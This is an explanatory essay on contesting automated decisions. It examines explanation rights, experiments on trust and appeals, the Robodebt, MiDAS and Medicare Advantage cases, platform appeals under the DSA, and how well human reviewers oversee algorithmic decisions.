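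Margot Kaminski replied in 2019 that the GDPR doesn't leave everything to individuals. Companies must also assess the risks of their systems in advance, and regulators can investigate them. Regulators learn where to look from individual requests, as they did from the French drivers' complaint. This is a good answer where regulators have the staff and the will to follow up, but a weaker one for an applicant who needs a car this month.

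Delay is probably the most serious practical problem. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK won her case in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. Later applicants benefit from both rulings without suing, but only if companies follow them. A company that expects few complaints and slow courts can save money by sending vague letters.

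Critics also object to what the letters contain. A lender can comply with most of these laws by naming a few factors it chooses, without revealing that another factor mattered almost as much. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU's requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" supports this view and rules out a letter that merely sounds plausible. Regulators could go further by requiring lenders to send the inputs with every refusal, which would cost little.

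A better explanation doesn't change whether a bad rule is lawful. A lender that honestly tells applicants they lost points for moving house has met its duty to explain, and they may have no legal ground to object unless the rule is discriminatory or breaks some other law. Defenders of these rights can reply that explanations at least make such rules visible, so that voters and regulators can decide whether to forbid them. German law, for example, already forbids companies to base a credit score exclusively on someone's address.

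## Do explanations help people contest, or discourage them?

The laws that entitle Ana to an explanation mostly assume that understanding a decision helps her contest it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that explanations can also make people less inclined to contest decisions. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, the researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked (a process explanation), others read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third group got no explanation.

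| Average rating on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

The researchers think the explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected. They estimate statistically that feeling respected accounts for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. But they varied only the explanations, not how respected people felt, so participants who trusted the process for some other reason may also have rated it as more respectful.

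The drop in willingness to appeal is sizeable, but the average with an explanation stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants still leaned towards appealing. They also had nothing at stake. Someone who has really lost a case has more reason to appeal, but has to find the time and money. There is very little evidence about such people. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of the research, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

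These ratings don't show whether the participants should have appealed. The explanations discouraged a pointless appeal if the imagined ruling was sound, but a good one if it was mistaken. An experiment with imagined cases is badly suited to finding out which, because participants know only what the researchers tell them. Ana would see at once that a debt of €12,600 was wrong, because she paid off part of it herself. Someone imagining Ana's refusal has no such memory to check the letter against.

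### What makes a decision seem fair

Earlier experiments mostly measured how fair a decision seemed, and several suggest that explaining a decision is only one way to make it seem fairer. In 2023 Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations improved ratings of how well the lender had informed the applicant, and a way to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, although other experiments have found that it does.

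Lyons and colleagues asked people in 2022 to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Their reasons included dignity, but they also hoped that a reviewer would understand their situation accurately and that they would be more likely to win. So people who ask for a human reviewer may want a better decision as much as more respectful treatment.

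Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report something similar about courts in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In two experiments, people thought AI judges were less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that people could interpret.

The content of the reasons matters too. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 people in Germany with three decisions by public authorities: whether an asylum seeker could move closer to his sister, whether a child got a place in a bilingual nursery, and whether a student could start a master's degree. Each participant learned that either a human or a machine had decided, and saw one of five kinds of reasoning:

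- no reasons at all
- an empty statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria
- the criteria, with an account of how they applied to this person
- the criteria, with an account of what would have changed the result

Henning and Langenbach's participants found decisions fairer when they came with reasons about the individual case than when they came with no reasons or with more formal, abstract ones. These case-specific reasons raised the perceived fairness of machine decisions more than that of human decisions, and in some cases practically closed the gap between the two. People apparently care about the content of a reason. But the participants were judging other people's cases and couldn't check whether the case-specific reasons were true, so a well-written false reason might have done just as well.

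A 1978 experiment suggests that empty reasons work when little is at stake. Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason. When the person had a lot of pages, it worked no better than giving no reason. Losing a loan matters far more than losing a place in a queue, so Ana's lender probably couldn't satisfy many applicants with a letter that gave an empty reason, and would have to write one that seemed to be about them.

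Binns and colleagues found in 2018 that the style of an explanation may matter less than researchers expect. In one laboratory study and two online ones, they gave people scenarios such as a refused loan and explained the decision in different ways, such as by showing how much each factor had counted or by describing a similar past case. The style made a clear difference only when the same person saw several styles and could compare them, whereas real applicants normally see only one. Some participants also objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage", and more detail about the calculation wouldn't answer that objection.

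Ratings of fairness also depend on whether people like the result. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 people who were assigned university course topics through an identical process but given different accounts of whether a human or an AI had chosen. Their views depended on whether they liked the result, not on who they were told had decided. A lender that surveys all its applicants could therefore get good fairness ratings just by approving most of them. The Dublin researchers avoided this problem by giving every participant an unfavorable decision.

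### Feeling respected, understanding, and spotting a mistake

Ana might want at least three things from an explanation: to feel that the lender respects her, to understand the decision, and to notice if it is wrong. An explanation can give her one of these without the others. Studies often treat a higher rating for trust or fairness as a sign that an explanation has worked, but such a rating may not show that it achieved all three.

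People can feel more fairly treated when they are heard, even if they have no influence on the decision. In an experiment that Lind, Kanfer and Earley published in 1990, students worked towards a goal set by an experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A lender could likewise make applicants feel more fairly treated by inviting comments that nobody reads.

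Explanations can also improve understanding without changing trust. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues had 199 people study an algorithm for university admissions and tested what they had learned. Participants understood the algorithm better if they could try out different applicants or see its inner workings, but they didn't trust its decisions any more or less. In the Dublin study, by contrast, a short explanation raised trust considerably. One possible reason is that the Dublin participants imagined being a party to the case, while Cheng's were studying an algorithm. If so, the explanation in Dublin may have raised trust because of what it conveyed about the court's attitude rather than what people learned from it.

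People also overestimate how much they have understood. Chromik and colleagues showed this in 2021 with 40 people in a supervised study and 107 online. They gave participants SHAP explanations, which show how much each feature contributed to an individual prediction. Participants rated their own understanding lower after they had to answer questions about how the model behaved, a test that most people who get a letter from a lender never take.

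There has been much less research on whether explanations help people notice that something is wrong. Dodge and colleagues came close in 2019, when they asked about 160 people to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. The researchers had reduced the model's racial bias in some versions but not in others. One style of explanation, which said that the defendant would have got a better prediction if he had been white, worked well for exposing unfairness in a single case, while other styles were better suited to exposing problems with the whole model. Participants' existing views about using algorithms in court also affected their judgements.

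An explanation can also hide a problem. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, which their participants, who had legal training, agreed it shouldn't use. The researchers then wrote explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned correlated features instead. People who saw one of these were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as people who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. If such an explanation can mislead people with legal training, Ana is unlikely to notice the problem. She knows her own debts, but she has no special knowledge of which factors affect her lender's model.

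### Would justifications give people better grounds to object?

The explanations in all these experiments described how a decision was made. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people also need justifications, meaning the values and goals behind a system. They think a justification can help someone accept a decision or contest it, depending on whether the person agrees with the goals and whether the result fits them.

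Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. The agency intended to concentrate its more expensive support on people in the middle group. Suppose the system puts a 55-year-old in the lowest group. The agency might explain that her age and her time out of work lowered her rating. She can check both facts, find them correct, and have nothing more to say. If the agency also tells her that it gives people like her less training because it expects the money to achieve more elsewhere, she can reply that a public agency should help those who need it most. Or she may find the policy reasonable and drop her complaint.

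Kolářová and Schmude suggest that, to avoid becoming an advertisement, such a justification should give arguments on more than one side, invite disagreement, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. One of their designs lists points for and against the claim that a misclassification could harm jobseekers. But an agency might not volunteer the points against itself, so somebody else may have to write them.

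They also describe work by Lee and colleagues on a system for distributing donated food. Community members could choose which values the system prioritized, such as access to food or shorter journeys for drivers, and became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. The people affected had helped set the goals, so their acceptance wasn't just a reaction to good wording.

Kolářová and Schmude present a position, not an experiment, so their work doesn't show that people who receive justifications find better grounds to object. In a 2023 study with 30 participants, Schmude and colleagues explained a high-risk decision system through text, dialogue or an interactive display, and found that the way people understood the system affected how fair they thought it was. They didn't compare explanations with justifications. To do that, researchers could give the two to different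 groups, ask everyone to write an objection, and have independent judges assess the objections without knowing which text each writer had read.

Justifications might soothe people more than explanations do, without being more useful. A borrower may readily agree that a lender should lend responsibly and not ask whether it has her debts right. Ana needs the €12,600 figure more than the lender's policy on affordable credit.

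### Two ways to get fewer appeals

Fewer appeals could mean that people have seen that the decisions against them are sound, or that they have come to trust decisions they should have contested. The total number of appeals can be identical in both cases. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and tries out two letters:

| | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | All appeals |
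|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 500 |
| Letter A | 140 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 300 |
| Letter B | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 300 |

Letter A helps people tell whether they have a case. Letter B makes everyone less likely to appeal, whether or not they have a case. If *h* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *f* is the share of rightly refused people who do, the difference *h* − *f* measures how well appeals separate the two groups. It is 0.5 for letter A, and zero for both letter B and no explanation. But *h* also matters by itself. If a letter stopped all rightly refused people from appealing, but only 60 wrongly refused people still appealed, the difference would be 0.3. Yet 40 fewer people with a good case would appeal than with no explanation.

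An experiment therefore has to include both right and wrong decisions, each with and without an explanation. Schoeffer and Kühl proposed a similar standard for perceptions in 2021, arguing that an effective explanation should make a system seem fairer if and only if the system is fair. An explanation that increases trust in an unfair system fails that standard.

Participants would also need some way of recognising a mistake. Researchers could pay people to transcribe documents, have software reject some good transcriptions and some bad ones, and let people appeal for a small fee. Without the fee, everyone might as well appeal. The researchers should record people's grounds for appeal, to see whether they have found the actual mistake or are just annoyed. An extra group could receive an empty explanation, as in Henning and Langenbach's study. Afterwards the researchers would have to reveal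 the deception and pay everyone properly.

A real lender could learn much the same without deceiving anybody. It could send the two letters to refused applicants at random, then have someone recheck a random sample of the refusals. The sample has to include uncontested refusals, because a lender that checks only contested ones would never find the 140 wrongly refused people whom letter B discouraged from contesting.

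### Explaining in order to persuade

Many organisations already test different versions of their letters. If Ana's lender keeps whichever version brings in the fewest complaints, it may well choose letter B, even if nobody there means to mislead her and the letter contains no false statements.

In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson described how we can stop reasoning with people and see them instead as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". An explanation can treat Ana this way while appearing to reason with her. If the lender picks true facts to calm her down rather than to help her decide whether the lender is right, it treats her judgement as an obstacle. That is hard to reconcile with treating her as an agent with reasons of her own.

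One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the lender would still send the letter if it led more wrongly refused people to appeal. Another is to imagine adding this sentence to the letter: "We chose this wording because it makes people less likely to appeal." If that sentence would ruin the letter's effect, the letter doesn't work by giving Ana good reasons. It also seems unlikely that people could reasonably endorse being addressed like this, and reasonable endorsement is the test Rubel and colleagues apply to whole systems.

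This also limits what the Dublin findings show about respect. Recognition respect, in Darwall's sense, depends on how the lender treats Ana. If she feels respected, that is at most evidence that the lender respected her, and it is weak evidence if the lender designed its letter to make her feel that way. She could feel respected by a lender that never opened her bank's letter, or insulted by one that checked every figure twice but wrote to her bluntly.

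A good reply to this suspicion of reassuring explanations is that people are also owed reassurance when it is accurate. Suppose an applicant's debts really are 35% of her income, but she suspects that the lender has lost her payslips. If a clear letter shows her that the lender used the right income, she can stop worrying about the payslips and think about what to do next. Leaving her in doubt would be unkind, and she might spend weeks on an appeal she can't win. That could also hurt Ana, whose appeal would have to wait behind hers. Marius Claudy, one of the Dublin researchers, says that explanations signal that a court respects people's need to understand the decision affecting them. When the court has taken care over the decision, that signal is true and sending it isn't manipulative.

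The lender can honestly reassure people only if it has checked for mistakes and its letter would have been different if there had been one. A general account of how carefully it tests its models doesn't meet this condition, because people get the same text whether they were refused rightly or wrongly. To be useful, the letter must contain something the reader can compare with what she knows. General information can be enough, as it was in the Robodebt case, where people could compare the rule with their own earnings.

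Kolářová and Schmude add that institutions, not individuals, should carry the main responsibility for checking whether decisions are legitimate. People who do suspect a mistake still need a simple way to raise it. Offering one needn't make the lender look less trustworthy, since participants in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment thought a procedure fairer when there was a way to contest it. If the lender sent its inputs with every refusal, along with the name of someone who would correct them, the applicant with the payslips would see that her figures were right and probably not pursue it further, while Ana would notice that her debts were wrong and call.

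## Do appeals and human reviewers correct wrong decisions?

Ana's call will get her the loan only if someone at the lender checks her debts, reruns the model and has the authority to change the result. Inquiries, court records and appeal statistics from real systems show that people who appeal often win, but most people never appeal. In two notorious benefit cases, successful appeals did little for anyone else.

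### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out false debt notices because it estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their yearly income by 26. It treated any shortfall in what they had reported as undeclared income, even though their benefits depended on what they earned and reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, or A$26,000, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her income over the whole year assigns her A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. An expert who advised the official inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the method works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

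The government wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes several years old, it used the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found in 2017 that the first letters had left out the dedicated helpline's number and hadn't explained averaging clearly. People therefore had to disprove debts that the government hadn't established, often without knowing how it had calculated them.

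Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Some of them appealed to a tribunal and won. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department accepted each defeat and didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its rulings, so the next person with the same problem usually had no precedent to cite.

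A test case finally stopped the scheme. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, sued in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis, shortly after announcing that it would no longer rely on averages alone. It promised refunds of A$721 million in 2020, settled a class action later that year, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

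### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The state was short of money. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy (2024), Michigan's unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. It sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, which produced false mismatches much as Robodebt did. It then sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, without telling them why they were suspected. They had ten days to answer, and the questionnaire often went to an online account they had stopped using. If they didn't reply, the system found them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. People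 could appeal, but many first heard about the finding when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline had passed.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people and announced $20.8 million in refunds, as Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports. Robert Charette gave a breakdown in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

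| Who made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together that makes about 44,000 false accusations, or 70% of the total. The better-known figure of 93% came from an earlier and smaller batch of fully automated cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says the state acknowledged that figure for findings made without human review.

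Findings with human involvement were wrong 44% of the time, about half as often as findings without it. The agency may have sent staff different kinds of cases, so this difference doesn't show that they caught half the errors. Even if their involvement reduced errors, it was not a reliable safeguard against wrongful accusations.

In Michigan, too, individual appeals didn't fix the system. Lawyers and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings by itself. The suit's 2017 settlement extended the review of old cases. A separate class action for damages, also filed in 2015, ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement. It covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. The computer had accused about 40,000 people, but the AI Incident Database reports that the lawyers'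 list of eligible people had only about 8,100 names.

### Was opacity to blame?

Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used a learned model. Anyone can check Robodebt's division with a calculator, and MiDAS followed rules that programmers wrote. People couldn't see what had gone wrong because the agencies hadn't told them, not because the calculation was too complex. In Robodebt's case, a letter saying "we divided your yearly income by 26" would have explained the calculation without any explanation method.

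Errors in a simple rule are easier to describe to a journalist, prove to a court and find in thousands of files, so they are probably overrepresented among known scandals. Those scandals therefore don't show that complex models are less dangerous. Rotterdam used a learned model with 315 inputs to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The people it chose could hardly have noticed a pattern from their own cases. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and showed in 2023 that being a woman, a parent or a poor speaker of Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had stopped using it in 2021, after its own auditors criticised it.

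### Most refusals go unchallenged

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance plans that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Some insurers use AI to review requests for approval, but the official statistics don't show how often it contributes to a denial.

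KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials (about 380,000). The other 3.7 million denials stood, including 3.6 million that nobody appealed.

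We can't tell from the reversal rate how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong. Assuming every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the unchallenged denials was wrong, to 98%, if all of them were. The table shows some possibilities in between.

| Share of unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
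|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180,000 | 68% |
| 10.5% | 380,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 730,000 | 34% |
| 50% | 1,810,000 | 17% |
| 80.7% | 2,930,000 | 11.5% |

Appeals therefore left most errors uncorrected if more than about one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong. That seems likely, because four in five of the challenged denials were overturned. But doctors may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would make the reversal rate much higher than the overall error rate. The sickest patients may also be least able to appeal, however strong their case. Only checking a random sample of unchallenged denials would settle this.

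A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake, because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Reversal rates also depend on who reviews the appeal and what happens next. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so the 67% doesn't show that the rate has fallen since 2024. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a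 reason to review the first appeal more carefully.

Successful appeals do provide a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show how to use this to test a company's claims about its accuracy. If *R* is the number of reversals, ε the share of them that weren't genuine admissions of error, and *F* the number of wrong decisions, then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

Suppose a platform aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. It has missed its target unless at least 17,000 of the reversals, about 36%, were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. This is true no matter who chose to appeal, because any wrong removals that went unappealed would only add to the total. But a low number of reversals doesn't show that the platform met its target, since it could keep the number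 low by making appeals difficult.

Comparing a reviewer's decision with the original can reveal errors only if both were based on the same rules and evidence. In Medicare Advantage, if half the reversals depended on new documents, the minimum share of denials that were wrong would drop from 9.3% to about 4.6%.

### Winning against a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge online platforms' moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Courts could not have handled anywhere near that number of corrections, which is almost 50 million.

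It is hard to say what share of moderation decisions people appealed, because the platforms' records of those decisions are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million decisions that eight platforms entered in the EU's public database in the second half of 2025, which suggests that appeals are rare. But Facebook and Instagram, for example, recorded no fully automated decisions in the database, although their own reports describe extensive automation.

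People who complain that a platform has left harmful content up may do worse. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested this by reporting illegal content and complaining when platforms refused to act. Arimont (2026) told the European Commission in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* that 24% of these complaints succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025.

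Independent bodies overturn platforms' decisions more often than platforms reverse their own, though they also see different cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers over 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre ruled for the user in 88% of them, mostly because in 7,378 cases the platform hadn't sent the disputed content and the user won by default. Where the centre could see the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. For suspended accounts the figure was 35%, but it is based on fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes, because platforms had sent material for so few.

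A default win may change very little, because these rulings aren't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report on cases at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where some of them work. After proceedings there, TikTok handled the content as User Rights had recommended in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted from TikTok 69% of the time and from Meta less than 7%. Counting wins without checking whether the platform restored the post would make the system look much more effective than it is.

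### How well do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Many people want a human to review their case, and many laws entitle them to this. Whether it helps depends on what the reviewer does. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks mentioned lack of time and fear of their superiors' reaction, though they might also rarely disagree with a system that was very accurate.

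Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers know which advice is bad. In one of the largest, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, published the same year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applications. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

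People may defer to advice whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and reported in 2023 that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice. If people defer to both, replacing the model's recommendation with a senior colleague's wouldn't make the reviewer more independent.

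Explanations don't seem to help people catch a model's errors. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the improvement could have been due to chance. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations made no clear difference.

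Human review worked better at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. A software fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Participants in laboratory experiments often have little information besides the advice, but the hotline staff could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records.

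People can also make better decisions than the model they are supposed to supervise. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a risk assessment only in randomly chosen cases. The assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's bail decisions, and following it automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own.

Most of these people were making a first decision with advice, not hearing an appeal. A reviewer who has Ana's complaint and a letter from her bank has a specific reason to doubt the file, and should do better than one who must find the mistake unprompted. General quality checks can be ineffective even when no model is involved. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra review. A study by Ames and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that the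 review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent the decisions back.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable without making them safe. An agency can adopt a doubtful model because an official will supervise it, then blame the official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first show that the model is suitable and that their form of oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could use the model only if the public approved.

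Even weak oversight can catch some errors, as it seems to have done in Allegheny County. Green's argument is a reason to stop treating the presence of human reviewers as proof of safety, not a reason to remove them. A lender could test its oversight cheaply by slipping files with known mistakes into its officers' queue and counting how many they catch. If the officers miss most of the mistakes, the lender needs to give them more time or better evidence, or stop relying on them.

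### A reason that anyone can look up

Reviewers and the people affected by a decision do better when they can check it against something outside the system, as an Indian customs case shows. On 11 August 2026 the Commissioner of Customs in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics. The company said that the Commissioner had used AI without independent thought, and that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order appeared in no law report or database. It asked for copies and didn't get them. On 30 October the Bombay High Court quashed the order with the agreement of the government's lawyers and told the Commissioner's office to hear the matter again within eight weeks.

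Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) points out that the court recorded the company's claims but did not record checking the citations itself or the department admitting that it had used AI. Still, the company didn't need to know anything about a model to challenge the citations. A clerk with access to a law library could have found that the judgments were missing, even if the most complicated language model had produced the citations. If the order had relied on an unexplained risk score, the company would have had nothing to look up and would have depended on the customs office's own records.

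Eight weeks earlier, in a similar case, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), India's Supreme Court had checked the citations itself. A customs officer in Surat had fined a man about 4.25 billion rupees for allegedly passing off natural diamonds as lab-grown. The judges found that some of the rulings the officer cited didn't exist, and that some real ones didn't support his points. They set the penalty aside and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank. A person had signed the order and a High Court had dismissed an appeal against it, but neither step had exposed errors that a few searches would have revealed.

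Proving that a checkable reason is false doesn't prove that the result is wrong. The diamonds may have been natural, and Quanta may receive the same order again, this time with genuine citations. Ana's position is stronger because the false statement in her file is one of the numbers that determined the result.

### Correcting one decision or all of them

Individual appeals suit mistakes that affect only one person, such as a bank letter put in the wrong file. They work poorly for a fault that affects thousands, because each person has to notice it, prove it and meet the deadline. The organisation can also concede the few cases that people bring and change nothing else. Diakopoulos describes research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of real disputes about AI, in which operators' tactics included making strategic concessions, delaying, denying responsibility and withholding information. When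 the department running Robodebt lost at the tribunal and did not appeal, the effect was much the same as a strategic concession, whatever the department intended.

People who act together can share costs and compare cases. If twenty applicants find that the same credit bureau still lists loans they have repaid, they have evidence of a faulty process that none of them had alone. Unions and public-interest groups can also keep up the pressure for years, as they had to in Michigan. But collective action is slow and can exclude most of the people harmed, as the list of 8,100 names shows. It also works best when everyone has the same complaint.

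Organisations could correct many mistakes without waiting for anyone to complain. Once Ana's lender knows that the bureau was late in removing her loan, it can search for other refused applicants whose loans ended around the same time, get their current figures, rerun the model that refused them and write to those it would now approve. A good audit trail helps with this. The work falls to the lender, so correction no longer depends on who has the time or confidence to appeal. Michigan's review did this belatedly, reversing findings against people whether or not they had challenged them.

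The lender probably won't do this voluntarily if it has plenty of other applicants, and an agency that profits from its mistakes has even less reason to. When a successful appeal reveals an error that may affect others, a regulator could require the decision-maker to look for them and report how many it found. Where the cause is unclear, a more modest alternative is the Medicare Advantage rule, which automatically sends denials upheld on appeal to an independent reviewer, though it helps only patients who appealed.

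Some systems are too faulty to correct case by case. Averaging income couldn't establish what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, so the Australian government had to stop using it as proof of debt. Withdrawal is also the right remedy if an organisation can't tell which of its decisions are wrong, which is more likely with an opaque model than with a bad rule. But withdrawing a system that gets most cases right may mean replacing it with something slower or less accurate. Withdrawal also doesn't repair past decisions. The Australian government stopped relying on averages in November 2019 but didn't promise refunds until May 2020.
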